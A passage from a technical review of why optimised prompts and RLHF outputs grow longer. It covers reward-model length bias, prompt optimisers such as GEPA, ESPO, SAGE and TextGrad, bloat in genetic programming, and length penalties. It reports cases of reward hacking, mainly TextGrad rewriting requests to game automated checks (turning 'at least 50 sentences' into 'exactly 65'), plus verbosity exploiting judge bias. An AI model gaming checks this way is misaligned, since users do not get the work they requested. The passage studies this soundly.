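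- They added a length penalty, (1 − length/N) × σ, to the reward. N was roughly the starting model's average length and σ the typical spread of the rewards, so a response twice as long as N lost one standard deviation of reward.
- They rescaled the rewards using their running mean and standard deviation, a common way to stabilise training.

They made three more changes to the training of the reward model:

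- They balanced the data so that the preferred response was longer by a given amount as often as it was shorter by that amount.
- They added pairs in which a response to the right question beat a response to a different one.
- They kept only about half of the pairs, those on which an earlier reward model had low confidence.

The table gives the average length in tokens and the win rate against standard training, as judged by the panel of models.

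| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 100, 42% | 203, 42% | 59, 37% |
| Standard training | 230, 50% | 257, 50% | 94, 50% |
| Stronger penalty for drift | 120, 45% | 250, 45% | 97, 43% |
| Long responses left out | 127, 48% | training failed | training failed |
| Length penalty | training failed | training failed | 72, 44% |
| Rescaled rewards | 128, 49% | 249, 46% | 82, 41% |
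| Balanced data | no result | 148, 57% | 82, 44% |
| Mismatched pairs added | 139, 49% | 256, 58% | 112, 44% |
| Low-confidence pairs only | 141, 44% | 244, 44% | 97, 50% |

No method worked on every dataset. Rescaling the rewards cut the average length on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 128 with no clear loss in win rate, but on RLCD it lowered the win rate by nine points. Training with the explicit length penalty succeeded only on RLCD, where it removed about two-thirds of the growth in length and kept about half of the improvement in win rate. If the panel favoured long answers, these win rates somewhat understate the quality of the shorter ones.

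The best result came from balancing the data on Stack. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and responses became shorter than the starting model's and beat those from standard training 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation stayed at 0.62 after balancing, and responses still grew longer. On WebGPT, it fell to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy also dropped from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. In a separate experiment, a reward model for harmlessness had a correlation of about −0.3, and training on it didn't lengthen responses. On Stack, on RLCD and for harmlessness, the sign of the correlation predicted whether responses would grow longer.

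The correlation between score and length poorly predicted how much responses lengthened. On WebGPT, keeping only the low-confidence pairs lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.72 to 0.67, but responses averaged 141 tokens instead of 230. On RLCD, adding mismatched pairs lowered the correlation from 0.67 to 0.43, yet responses grew to 112 tokens, longer than under standard training.

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) report a sharper mismatch in *Loose lips sink ships*, which also proposes using a second reward model to absorb the length bias. On a set of helpful and harmless conversations, the correlation between their ordinary reward models' scores and response length was 0.39 for BLOOMZ, 0.28 for LLaMA and 0.18 for Alpaca. Training lengthened the three models' responses by 2%, 7% and 34% respectively, so the model with the weakest correlation had the largest increase. This may be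 because the correlations appear to be measured across responses to different questions, whereas training selects between responses to the same question. Training also ran for many steps, and a correlation measured at the start can't show how later responses will vary.

### Which premises still hold

The argument needs a scorer that favours length, candidates that differ in length, and nothing strong enough to hold length down.

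The bias is the least certain of these in 2026. Audits differ on how much current judges favour length, and a rubric that rewards brevity could make the selection term negative. But only a very small bias would be negligible over a long run. A quarter of the bias in the refund example would still add 75 words in thirty rounds.

When the text being optimised is an instruction, the judge usually reads the responses, not the prompt, so its bias lengthens the prompt only if longer prompts tend to produce longer responses. Suppose the two lengths have a correlation of 0.3 and the prompt's length has no other connection to the score. The 0.14 in the example then becomes 0.04, and prompts with the same 50-word spread grow by about 3 words a round. The bias could also shorten the prompt. If the judge favours long replies, an optimiser would tend to drop any rule that limits their length, and might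 end up with a short prompt that makes the assistant long-winded.

Variation in length is easier to establish. Singhal and colleagues' results from choosing the longest of eight responses show that length varied widely in 2023, and a proposer that can rewrite a whole prompt can also vary its length widely. The variation disappears if a hard cap leaves every candidate at the limit.

In RLHF, the penalty for drifting from the initial model also restrains length. When Shen and colleagues removed this penalty in a summarisation task, the average summary grew from 51 to 220 tokens and the win rate fell from 58% to 42%. GEPA has no comparable penalty for moving away from the seed prompt, so under a biased judge only a loss of quality or the proposer's own edits would limit a prompt's length.

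Scoring against an answer key removes the bias if the scorer works properly. Shapira and colleagues call a bias in such a scorer a specification failure. For example, if the shop's program checked only whether the correct delivery date appeared somewhere in the reply, a reply listing every date that week would pass.

Selection can favour longer prompts even when a perfect answer key does the scoring, because the selection term is also positive when longer prompts work better. In *ESPO*, six of the seven benchmarks had answer keys, and GEPA's prompts still grew from an average of 214 characters to 1,878. Average accuracy rose from 31% to 71%, so at least some of the added text was probably useful. The seed prompts were deliberately poor, so they left much room for improvement.

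*ESPO* attributes part of the excess length to noise, since an optimiser that compares about ten candidates on 30 examples may choose a verbose one that was merely lucky. The noise is large enough that if ten candidates were all 70% accurate and their errors were independent, the luckiest would score about 83% on average. But a terse candidate is just as likely to be lucky, so noise alone doesn't make prompts longer. It weakens selection against useless text, so the prompt grows if the proposer's edits add more words than they remove.

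## Why instructions grow even when the scorer ignores length

Suppose the shop replaces its judge with a faultless answer key that ignores length. Its prompt can still grow from 60 words to 560, because every edit adds a 25-word rule and none removes one. In the Price equation, this growth is the transmission term, the change in length that comes from the edits themselves. It happens as long as the edited versions pass the scorer, even if the scorer doesn't favour long prompts.

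### A rule for every failure

In an optimiser such as GEPA, the proposer writes new rules in response to bad replies. A useless rule doesn't produce a bad reply, so the proposer can see it in the prompt but has no evidence against it.

*SAGE* splits the work of proposing prompts among several agents, which are language models that can also run code. An analyser looks for errors that the current prompts cause. Investigators count how often each error occurs and consider whether a fix would harm other cases, and a generator then writes the new prompt. No agent has the job of finding unnecessary rules.

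A proposer may well delete a rule that appears to cause a failure, but a rule that has no effect gives it no such reason for deletion. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running prompt optimisers on contract review and code assessment. In one case, a data bug marked a contract without mandatory tax clauses as acceptable. The agent's correct warning about the missing clauses therefore counted as an error, and the optimiser removed the tax rules from the prompt.

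Even a rule that causes failures can stay in the prompt, because the proposer can add an exception instead of removing it. One of Wahi's prompts had a section that began with an instruction to read a reference file, and four test cases timed out because the agent had no tools for reading files. The optimiser added a rule further down against calling file tools when there were none, which fixed two of the cases. It then reworded the rule as an explicit override and moved it above the original instruction, and all four passed. The prompt now contained both the instruction and a paragraph cancelling it, though making the instruction conditional might have worked in fewer words.

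Useless rules often enter a prompt alongside useful ones. Suppose the proposer sees three failures and writes three rules, of which one works. That rule raises the score, and because the optimiser scores the prompt as a whole, all three rules stay. Deleting the two useless rules later wouldn't change the score. GEPA and SAGE both accept a new version only if it scores higher than the old one, so they would reject the deletion unless the same version also included an improvement. Wahi's system also accepts ties, so it could keep the deletion, but it could also keep useless additions.

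Wahi normally limits each round to two changed instructions and one new example, on the grounds that a loop that can append freely will eventually "encode the training set one narrow rule at a time". The limit rises to five changes when two existing rules contradict each other. These limits slow growth, but an optimiser that only adds will still produce a long prompt if it runs long enough.

### What thirty examples can show

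A rule that does slight harm should lower the score, and selection should then remove it. The trouble is that validation sets are small. *ESPO*, for example, chooses between prompts on 30 examples. If a prompt's true accuracy is 70%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) ≈ 0.084,

or about 8 percentage points. The measured figure will fall anywhere between roughly 54% and 86% in 95% of samples. One example is worth 3.3 points, so a rule that costs a single point is far below what the set can resolve. Wahi's held-out sets mostly had four to eight cases, where one case is worth 12 to 25 points.

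Comparing two prompts on the same examples removes some of this noise, since a hard conversation is usually hard for both, but not enough to detect small differences reliably. Suppose the shop's prompt has a superfluous rule about gift wrapping. In 3% of conversations the rule turns a correct reply into a wrong one, and in 2% it does the reverse, so it lowers true accuracy by one percentage point. On 30 conversations, the prompt with the rule would score higher than the prompt without it 23% of the time, the same 36% of the time, and lower 41% of the time. An optimiser that deletes a rule only if the score improves would therefore keep this one 59% of the time. The shop would need about 2,000 conversations for the one-point drop to be twice its standard error.

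Twenty rules like this could together lower the shop's accuracy by up to 20 points, which would be easy to notice. But the optimiser usually considers one edit at a time, and each rule looks harmless alone. If a rule has no effect on accuracy, more data won't help, because the instructions are equally accurate with or without it and the score gives no reason to prefer the shorter version.

### ESPO's three causes

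ESPO attributes bloat in GEPA to three features of the optimiser. One is that the proposer sees only 3 to 8 failures in a round and so writes rules for symptoms instead of causes. An example from tweet classification shows how this could happen. A model that had to rate tweets as positive, negative or neutral made 16 errors. In four of them, it rated factual sports reports as positive because they contained words such as "wins", and the suggested fix was a rule that factual reports are neutral. In another four, it rated rankings and "top five" lists as neutral, although they were labelled positive even when they were factual. A proposer that saw only the sports tweets would write a rule that causes more errors on rankings, and a later round would have to add an exception. If it saw both groups, it could write one rule that distinguishes them.

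ESPO estimates how long the proposer would take to see every kind of error with a coupon-collector argument, named after the problem of how many packets one must buy to complete a set of cards. Suppose n errors fall into K patterns, the rarest pattern contains n_min errors, and the proposer sees m random errors a round. It will have seen all the patterns with probability at least 1 − δ after

T = n · ln(K/δ) / (m · n_min)

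rounds. To derive this, note that a random error misses the rarest pattern with probability 1 − n_min/n, so mT errors all miss it with probability at most e^(−mT·n_min/n). Multiplying by K covers the chance of missing any of the patterns, and setting the result equal to δ gives the formula. With 20 errors, five patterns, two errors in the rarest and three errors a round, a 95% chance takes 20 × ln(100) / 6 ≈ 15 rounds.

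This figure is an upper bound, so GEPA may need fewer than about 15 rounds. If the five patterns contain 2, 4, 4, 5 and 5 errors, ten rounds are enough. The formula also assumes that the errors stay the same. A working optimiser fixes some of them as it goes, so the rare ones make up a growing share of those left and turn up sooner.

ESPO's second criticism of GEPA is that it makes only one kind of edit and adds more rules when that edit fails. ESPO uses four kinds. It revises the prompt to address the causes of errors, merges rules without lengthening the prompt, softens or removes rules that apply too often, and adds facts from the examples. The second and third shorten the prompt or keep its length the same, so they counter growth as well as adding variety.

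The remaining cause is noisy selection, which can let a verbose prompt win by luck. To reduce this noise, ESPO draws 20 samples with replacement from the 30 validation examples and picks the candidate that wins most often. This tests whether a win depends on a few examples, but it can't show whether the candidate would also win on examples outside the 30. ESPO's formula for the selection error nevertheless shrinks towards zero as the number of resamples grows, which can't be right while the validation set stays the same.

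ESPO added each of the three remedies to GEPA separately, and none changed the length of its prompts much. GEPA's prompts averaged 1,878 characters without the remedies, 1,843 when the proposer saw all the errors, 1,816 with resampling, and 1,924 with the four kinds of edit. The complete system's prompts averaged 1,004. ESPO concludes that bloat goes away only when an optimiser fixes all three problems together.

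That is possible, but the complete system differs from GEPA in other ways. It makes only two rounds of refinements after its first set of candidates, which leaves fewer chances for rules to accumulate. It also picks the shorter of two prompts with equal scores. Accuracy on 30 examples can take only 31 values, so ties among ten candidates should be common, and this tie-breaking rule could account for part of the reduction.

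Changing one setting at a time inside ESPO doesn't settle why instructions grow either. On the tweets, the final prompt had 774 characters when the proposer was given every error, and 1,015, 1,148 and 1,100 characters when it was given 3, 8 and 15. If giving it only some of the errors causes bloat, the prompt should have been longest with 3. With one kind of edit instead of four, the prompt had 806 characters, hardly more than 774. The clearest trend was in resampling, where the length fell from 1,214 characters with one resample to 958 with ten and 774 with twenty.

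ESPO presents evidence that its remedies shorten prompts when combined, but its explanation of how the bloat arises is untested. Nobody counted redundant or contradictory rules in GEPA's prompts, or checked whether growth slows once the proposer has been shown every pattern.

### Bloat in genetic programming

Researchers in genetic programming have faced the same problem since the 1990s. Their programs are often trees of instructions. Mutation randomly changes part of a tree, and crossover replaces a branch of one tree with one from another. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Fitness Causes Bloat*, evolved programs that made an artificial ant follow a trail. They compared runs with and without selection for fitness and concluded that selection caused the programs to grow.

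Their explanation is that, after a while, the search mostly finds programs that are exactly as good as the ones it already has. There are usually many more long programs than short ones that do the same thing, so a random search among them drifts towards longer ones. Suppose the shop's prompt needs 12 rules and there are 100 harmless but useless ones it could also contain. Ignoring wording and order, one prompt has only the 12 rules, 100 have one useless rule as well, 4,950 have two and 161,700 have three, so a prompt picked at random from these would almost never be the shortest.

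A rival theory is that useless code protects a program from damage. *On The Nature Of The Phenotype In Tree Genetic Programming* cites several studies which found that random changes are more likely to harm a program than to improve it. If a program has ten instructions and all of them matter, a mutation of one instruction always hits something important. If the program also has 90 idle instructions, the mutation hits something important only 10% of the time, so more of the program's descendants work, even though the program itself works no better.

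*The Struggle for Existence* (2023) tested the protective theory on programs that die before they reach their later instructions, so the extra code never runs. Longer programs were fitter when each program could have at most one mutation. They had no advantage when every instruction had its own chance of mutating, because idle instructions then didn't draw mutations away from the important ones. Protection can therefore cause bloat under some kinds of mutation. *The Evolution of Size and Shape* also tested the theory and found it incomplete. The paper attributes bloat mainly to how fitness is distributed among possible programs, which is close to the counting argument.

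Other theories depend on the shape of the trees. *A Survey on Techniques of Improving Generalization Ability of Genetic Programming Solutions* (2012) describes the removal bias theory, which starts from the observation that inactive code tends to lie low in the tree, in branches that are smaller than average. Replacing such a branch doesn't change the program's behaviour, and the new branch is typically larger, so the program grows without losing fitness. Crossover bias theory assumes instead that swapping branches doesn't change the average program size. But programs below a certain size can't do the task, so selection removes them and the average rises.

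Growth can continue long after fitness stops improving. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), trees kept growing even after every program had the same fitness. Crossover still damaged some offspring in later generations, and the loss of smaller trees was enough to keep the average size rising over thousands of generations. Most runs stopped only because they hit a limit of a million nodes. In *Quadratic Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Langdon predicted that program size would eventually grow with the square of the number of generations. Runs of up to 600 generations reached that rate on continuous problems, but growth slowed on discrete ones as the population converged.

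### Edits by a model are not random

The asymmetry between adding and deleting also applies to prompts, even if they have no branches. If the shop's prompt has 20 rules and 8 of them are useless, deleting one at random does harm 12 times out of 20, whereas adding a useless rule seldom does any. Prompts also have a minimum size, since one too short to contain the rules the task needs will score worse than longer ones.

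The counting argument is weaker for text because a language model doesn't sample evenly from all the prompts that would work. Its training or instructions could make it favour short ones, so the number of possible long prompts matters less than which prompts the model tends to write.

Idle sentences probably do little to protect useful ones. When a proposer rewrites a whole prompt, it has to copy every sentence, and each one has its own chance of being lost or garbled. Idle code gave no protection against a similar kind of mutation. When a proposer changes only one passage, it chooses that passage because of a failure, so idle sentences elsewhere don't draw the edit away. Repeating an important rule could help it survive, but that is different from adding idle sentences.

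Combining two prompts also differs from crossover, in which two trees swap branches and one gains what the other loses. A model that combines two ten-rule prompts with five rules in common can keep all fifteen distinct rules.

The biggest difference from genetic programming is the role of selection. Tackett, and later Langdon and Poli, traced growth in genetic programming to selection for fitness. But a proposer that adds a rule after every failure should lengthen prompts even if the surviving version is chosen at random. This would be easy to test by running an optimiser with random selection. If the prompts still grew, the edits would be responsible, whereas if they stopped growing, selection would matter more than the proposer's habit of adding rules suggests. Neither ESPO nor SAGE reports such a run.

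### Telling the proposer to avoid bloat

If the proposer's habits cause the growth, the obvious remedy is to ask it to be brief. SAGE did this in a list of six principles for its generator. One was to avoid bloat, because every sentence should earn its place. Another was to keep all existing rules from the parent prompt. The other four were to support every addition with evidence, write specific rules of the form "if X then Y", define concepts that the model confused, and include worked examples for unusual cases.

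Under these instructions, the generator could shorten a prompt only by tightening its wording. It could leave out a new rule that seemed unnecessary, but it could not remove a rule once added, even if later results didn't justify keeping it.

How much the prompts grew depended on the task. On FiNER, a financial benchmark in which a model sorts entities into fine-grained categories, SAGE's prompt grew to about 12,000 tokens over ten rounds. Two simpler strategies, a random search guided by errors and a genetic algorithm, levelled off near 3,000. On AppWorld, where an agent carries out tasks across everyday apps, SAGE ended with the shortest prompts, at about 1,500 tokens compared with about 3,000 for the genetic algorithm.

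The simpler strategies used the same proposer model and number of rounds as SAGE. Their instructions didn't ask for brevity, but they let the proposer restructure the prompt or take a completely different approach. On FiNER, their prompts were much shorter than SAGE's, whose generator was told to be brief but also to keep everything. The instructions may not fully explain this difference, because SAGE's agents also gave the generator far more detailed evidence about errors, and therefore more to write about.

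ESPO has a small example of the same difficulty. On the tweets, its strategy for softening or removing rules produced a candidate of 1,214 characters, about twice the seed's 609. The seed was deliberately bad, so some growth was probably necessary, but an instruction to remove rules evidently doesn't ensure a shorter prompt.

SAGE's prompts were the longest on one benchmark and the shortest on the other. Its generator had the same principles on both, so they can't explain the difference. SAGE says that on FiNER the generator kept adding rules to tell similar categories apart, while on AppWorld the analysis identified a specific fix. This is plausible, because 50 categories form 1,225 pairs that a model could confuse, and a proposer could write a separate rule for each. Problems with how an agent works through a task may give a proposer fewer chances to add rules.

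The amount of data could matter just as much. FiNER had 1,000 training examples and AppWorld had 90. If the unoptimised model failed as often on these as it did on the test sets, FiNER had about 290 failures to write rules for and AppWorld had about 33. A rule that corrected only two FiNER examples would raise the training score by 0.2 points, enough for SAGE to accept it. Running SAGE on 90 FiNER examples would help separate the two explanations, because there would be far fewer failures but the categories would be just as easy to confuse.

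## How much optimised instructions grow, and what the added text does

How much a prompt grows depends heavily on the optimiser, and some hardly lengthen prompts at all. *CAPO* (Zehle, Schlager and colleagues, 2025) provides the fairest comparison, because it tests four optimisers on the same tasks with the same pool of starting prompts. The tasks were rating the sentiment of film reviews, sorting news by topic, telling subjective sentences from objective ones, solving school maths problems, and choosing the likelier cause or effect of an event. Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote the starting prompts, which averaged 32 words. The table gives the average length in words of the best prompts and their accuracy on 500 held-out examples per task.

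| Optimiser | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-32B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting prompts | 32, 69.9% | 32, 66.1% | 32, 62.2% |
| EvoPromptGA | 29, 74.6% | 34, 75.1% | 29, 70.9% |
| OPRO | 46, 74.1% | 37, 70.5% | 33, 70.9% |
| CAPO | 199, 82.9% | 159, 79.2% | 159, 77.3% |
| PromptWizard | 738, 39.6% | 552, 56.3% | 798, 48.1% |

EvoPromptGA uses a language model to merge two prompts and rephrase the result. OPRO gives the model earlier prompts with their scores and a few examples of the task. Neither gives it the errors that a prompt caused, so the model has no failures to write rules for, and the prompts stayed short. This fits the idea that much growth comes from adding a rule for every failure, but EvoPromptGA's prompts may also be short because its standing instruction includes a demonstration with one-sentence prompts.

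OPRO added some useless text. Its best news prompt for Llama ended with "enabling informed decision-making with a standardized format for optimal processing and evaluation", which doesn't help distinguish sports from business. That prompt scored 89.4%, compared with 88.6% for the best starting prompt and 90.0% for a shorter one from EvoPromptGA. These are differences of three or four articles out of 500. On the cause-and-effect task, OPRO's best prompt was identical to the best starting prompt.

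Optimised prompts can also be shorter than the ones people write. In *Textual User Taste*, the study of prompts for user profiles, one optimised prompt was a third as long as the best hand-written one.

PromptWizard has a model criticise and rewrite the prompt, and it adds worked examples. Its prompts for Llama were 23 times as long as the starting prompts, and accuracy fell by 30 points, though length probably wasn't the main cause. PromptWizard scored 23.3% on news with four categories, and 50.3% and 51.9% on the two tasks with two possible answers, so it did no better than guessing. EvoPromptGA got almost the same news score, 23.2%, when it started from generic prompts that didn't name the task. Zehle and colleagues attribute that result to the model's answers containing no valid labels. Llama may also have failed to give valid labels with PromptWizard's prompts, whatever their length.

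With Qwen on the cause-and-effect task, PromptWizard's prompts averaged 337 words and scored 98.1%, while the 30-word starting prompts scored 98.3%. The extra 300 words were bloat, though they did no obvious harm. PromptWizard used only about 25,000 input tokens per optimisation on average, while the other optimisers could use 5 million, so its poor scores may partly reflect a short search.

### Worked examples and written rules

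CAPO's prompts were about five times as long as the starting prompts, but most of the new text was worked examples. CAPO merges and rephrases prompts much as EvoPromptGA does. It can also add up to five worked examples, and it subtracts a length penalty from each prompt's score. Across the three models, its best prompts averaged 172 words, of which 115 were examples and 58 were instructions, so the instructions less than doubled in length. For maths problems with Llama, examples took up 444 of 481 words, partly because they showed the reasoning as well as the answer.

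Those examples helped Llama with maths but not with news. When Zehle and colleagues ran CAPO without them, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.7% to 59.2% on maths but barely changed on news, going from 88.8% to 89.0%. The examples in the news prompts were therefore probably bloat.

Merging prompts also lengthened CAPO's instructions, independently of examples or failures. CAPO uses a fixed instruction to have the model merge two prompts into one, but the model sometimes just joined them end to end. The resulting prompts were repetitive, and they were longer than EvoPromptGA's even when CAPO ran without examples.

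One optimiser can look much more concise than another when prompt length includes worked examples as well as instructions. Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA's prompts were up to 9.2 times shorter than those of MIPROv2, which chooses instructions and worked examples together. GEPA's prompts also scored higher, averaging 67.0 across four benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, against 59.7 for MIPROv2's.

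The figure of 9.2 is the largest difference they found. Their overall comparison is inconsistent, because they describe GEPA's prompts as around 33% shorter than MIPROv2's in one place and as less than 33% of the size in another. If MIPROv2's prompts totalled 9,000 tokens, GEPA's would total about 6,000 by the first description and fewer than 3,000 by the second.

Neither description shows that GEPA keeps its instructions short, because most of the tokens in MIPROv2's prompts belong to examples, while most of those in GEPA's belong to instructions. If the online shop added four 300-word sample conversations to its original 60-word prompt, the result would contain no new rules but would be more than twice as long as the 560-word prompt with twenty extra rules.

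Agrawal and colleagues also observe that optimisers with higher scores tended to produce shorter prompts. They compared so few optimisers that this mostly reflects the difference between GEPA and MIPROv2. The seed prompts don't fit the pattern, since they were very short and scored lower than the prompts from either optimiser.

Worked examples also make repetition hard to interpret. *PrefPO* (Singhal, Tambwekar and Maamari, 2026) reports that 34% of the text in MIPROv2's prompts was repetitive, compared with 1.4% for the paper's own optimiser, also called PrefPO. The measure counts repeated three-word sequences. Worked examples tend to share labels and stock phrases, so a prompt can score badly without containing any redundant rules.

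The repetition doesn't seem to have hurt their accuracy much. On nine reasoning tasks with GPT-4o, MIPROv2 averaged 87.3%, GEPA 87.0% and PrefPO 87.5%. TextGrad, an optimiser whose prompts reached about 10,000 characters, had the lowest average of the four, at 85.0%.

### Fifteen rewrites

TextGrad produced the most extreme growth in the same study. It has a language model criticise the response to a prompt and then revise the prompt to address the criticism. PrefPO instead keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks two, and a judge compares their responses without seeing the prompts. The proposer then rewrites the losing prompt and adds the new version to the pool.

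Rahul Singhal and colleagues tested both on 148 writing requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum number of sentences. They chose requests that GPT-4o had failed at least once in 20 attempts. Each optimiser had 15 rounds to rewrite each request, and a rewritten request passed only if all 20 responses to it met the requirements. A third version, PrefPO-Minimal, also tells the proposer to make only minimal changes.

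| Optimiser | Length relative to the original | Requests passed | Prompts flagged for gaming the checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextGrad | 14.7 times | 84.5% | 86% |
| PrefPO | 4.7 times | 82.4% | 37% |
| PrefPO-Minimal | 2.2 times | 75.7% | 31% |

TextGrad's prompts were three times as long as PrefPO's and passed three more requests, a difference well within the margin of error. In one case, TextGrad's prompt had 4,002 characters, PrefPO's had 350 and PrefPO-Minimal's had 302, and all three passed every time. More than 90% of the text in that TextGrad prompt was therefore unnecessary for passing the checks.

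The evidence that PrefPO's own added text is unnecessary is weaker. PrefPO-Minimal passed ten fewer requests than PrefPO, with prompts less than half as long. This difference, too, could be due to chance, but some of the extra text may have helped.

These pass rates don't measure held-out quality as defined earlier, because each optimised prompt serves a single request and there are no unseen requests to test it on. A rule that helped with one request might be useless for another.

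Singhal and colleagues suggest two reasons why PrefPO's prompts grew less. One is that comparing two responses is easier than scoring one, which may lead to more cautious edits. The other is that PrefPO rewrites only the losing prompt, so changes don't build on each other as quickly.

A rough calculation supports the second reason. The published lengths are averages over all the prompts in the final pool. TextGrad revises one prompt 15 times, so its versions have been rewritten 7.5 times on average, counting the original as zero. In PrefPO's pool, the average after 15 rounds is only about two if every prompt is equally likely to be rewritten. TextGrad's prompts had gained 13.7 times the original length, or about 1.8 times the original length per rewrite. PrefPO's had gained 3.7 times, or about 1.9 per rewrite.

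On these figures, PrefPO just made fewer successive edits than TextGrad, and its edits were no terser. This assumes that TextGrad's average covers all of its versions and that each rewrite adds about the same amount of text, but neither is certain.

The instruction to make minimal changes did produce terser edits, with a gain of about 0.6 original lengths per rewrite.

Much of the text that TextGrad added changed the task in ways that made it easier to pass. One request required at least 50 sentences, and TextGrad changed this to exactly 65, which leaves room for miscounting. Other prompts banned words that the original request allowed. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, flagged 86% of TextGrad's prompts for gaming the checks in ways like these. It also flagged 12.8% of the original requests, which no optimiser had changed, so its absolute figures are probably too high. The gap between TextGrad and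 PrefPO is much larger than that error.

Selection keeps additions like these because they raise the score, but the user doesn't get the piece of writing they requested. The shop could have the same problem if a program checked whether every reply about refunds mentioned the thirty-day rule. An optimiser might add an instruction to begin all replies with the rule, including replies to customers who only want to know where their parcel is.

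### Growth after the score levels off

The last rewrites of a run often make the prompt longer without improving it. *Reflective Prompt Tuning through Language Model Function-Calling* tracked prompt length and scores over successive rounds on three benchmarks. On HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several passages, the largest gain came early. Scores on the development set, the examples used to choose the final prompt, then stayed about the same while the prompt kept growing. On Formula, a set of financial calculations, the score jumped after the first few revisions and then mostly levelled off, though the prompt continued to grow. Scores on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems, rose overall but fluctuated, and longer prompts from later rounds sometimes did worse than earlier ones.

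The method, RPT, includes two of the remedies from the previous section. It runs the prompt on the whole training set, sorts the errors into recurring types, and gives the proposer a report on the common ones, along with the reports from earlier rounds. It also tells the proposer to avoid redundancy and to prefer revising, merging or deleting instructions over adding broad new rules. The prompts still grew, and although these features may have slowed the growth, we can't tell by how much without a run that lacked them.

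RPT returns the prompt with the best score on the development set rather than the last one, so some of the late growth never reaches the user. Any optimiser can easily do the same. However, this doesn't remove useless rules from the selected prompt, and score differences between late versions may be mostly noise.

For HotpotQA, the prompt grew from about 70 words in the seed to about 560 in the final version, almost the same growth as in the shop's example. The added text as a whole was clearly useful. With GPT-5 as the proposer and GPT-4.1 answering the questions, accuracy on 500 unseen questions rose from 55.5% to 68.4%.

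Much of the added text concerns the form of the answer. If a passage gives a full date and the question asks for a year, the model must return only the year. If a passage contains "about 100", the model must answer "100". It must also leave out parts of names such as "City of" unless the question or the passage requires them. The benchmark compares each answer with a reference, so a correct answer in the wrong form can count as an error. Some of the improvement therefore comes from matching the form the answer key accepts, which would matter little to a person who only wanted to know the answer.

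Other rules require the model to follow every link between the passages, check who acquired whom in questions about takeovers, and compare all the candidates in questions about the first or the largest. A further group covers how confident the model should claim to be. Those rules wouldn't raise accuracy directly, but RPT can also optimise how well the model's stated confidence matches its results.

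The final prompt also repeats an instruction. Its section on extracting answers, its final checklist and its description of the output all ask for the shortest possible answer taken from the passage. As with the shop's duplicated rule about dates, the only way to tell whether the extra copies help is to delete them and score the prompt again.

The RPT study looked at which kinds of edits came before improvements. On HotpotQA, the largest gains followed rules about linking facts, checking the answer before giving it, and matching the level of detail in the question. On Formula, the clearest gains followed rules about units, scale and number format, while scores rose little or fell after the optimiser added some specialised financial rules. This is only weak evidence that the specialised rules were useless, because one revision can include several kinds of edits and the scores came from the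 training set. The optimiser may also have written those rules for errors that were unusually hard to fix.

### Detail that one model needs

Some growth comes from replacing a vague instruction with a procedure. One of GEPA's benchmarks tests a system that gets help from an outside model without revealing a user's private information. The seed instruction for rewriting the user's request is 25 words long and asks for a request that preserves privacy. GEPA's versions run to several hundred words and tell the model to replace names, dates and links with general descriptions, identify the kind of task the user wants done, and keep whatever the outside model needs to do it.

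With GPT-4.1 mini, the system's score on unseen requests rose from 78.6 to 94.5. The score combines response quality with how little private information leaked. GEPA could also rewrite the prompt for the other part of the system, which prepares the final response, so the longer request-writing prompt may not account for the whole gain. Still, the added text explained how to do the job, which the 25-word seed mostly lacked.

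Pandey, Ye and Li (2026), in *Beyond the Answer*, found less growth when they used a simplified version of GEPA on graduate-level science questions and on algebra proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify proofs. The final prompts often had about twice as many characters as the seeds. The seeds already contained a good deal of advice, such as to plan the proof before writing code, so there was less left to add than in GEPA's privacy task.

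The additions were more specific than the original advice. The algebra prompts gained Eisenstein's criterion (a test for whether a polynomial can be factored) and warnings about common mistakes in Lean. They also gained a procedure for handling false statements, to stop the model from inventing proofs of them. The science prompts gained advice on counting loops in quantum field theory.

These details helped some models more than others. Pandey and colleagues optimised the prompts with DeepSeek-V3.2 and then tested them on three other models. The percentages they report imply 36 problems in each set, so the table gives the number solved with the seed prompt and with the final prompt.

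| Model | Algebra, seed and final | Science, seed and final |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33, 36 | 32, 34 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 18, 22 | 32, 33 |
| GLM 5 | 33, 34 | 32, 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18, 18 | 29, 29 |

Claude showed no measured improvement with the longer prompts, so by the earlier definition the added text was bloat, at least on these problems. The same text may have been useful growth for DeepSeek, although a gain of two or three problems out of 36 could easily be luck. With a hand-written prompt telling it to think step by step, DeepSeek solved 35 of the algebra problems, one fewer than with the optimised prompt. Claude solved one more problem on each set with the hand-written prompt than with the optimised one.

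Pandey and colleagues take the growth as a sign that models need detailed prompts to reason well. DeepSeek did score higher with longer prompts, but their content had changed as well as their length. A fairer test would keep Eisenstein's criterion, the Lean warnings and the other new advice, cut everything else until the prompt was as short as the seed, and check whether DeepSeek still solved all 36 algebra problems.

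## What a length penalty is and the forms it takes

A length penalty puts a price on words. In its simplest form, the optimiser ranks prompts by

S − λ × L

instead of by their score S alone. L is the prompt's length, and the penalty weight λ is how much score one more word costs. Suppose the shop measures accuracy in percentage points and sets λ at 0.01 points per word. A 25-word rule then costs a quarter of a point, so keeping it pays only if it raises accuracy by more than that. The eight useless rules in the shop's prompt cost 2 points together, and a version without them would beat the current one.

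λ is therefore an exchange rate between accuracy and length, and the price of tokens alone justifies only a very low rate. Suppose a wrong reply costs the shop one dollar, so that a point of accuracy is worth one cent per conversation. At one dollar per million tokens, 300 extra words cost about 0.04 cents per conversation, the equivalent of 0.04 points. With λ at 0.01, the penalty charges 3 points for them, 75 times as much. An agent that reads its prompt twenty times per task would raise the true cost to 0.8 points. Delay, maintenance, distraction or a biased scorer would have to justify the rest.

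### Parsimony pressure

Researchers in genetic programming have long used the same formula, which they call parsimony pressure. They subtract an amount c from a program's fitness for every instruction it contains. The Price equation gives one way to set c. If candidates leave descendants in proportion to their penalised scores, the selection term depends on

Cov(S − cL, L) = Cov(S, L) − c × Var(L),

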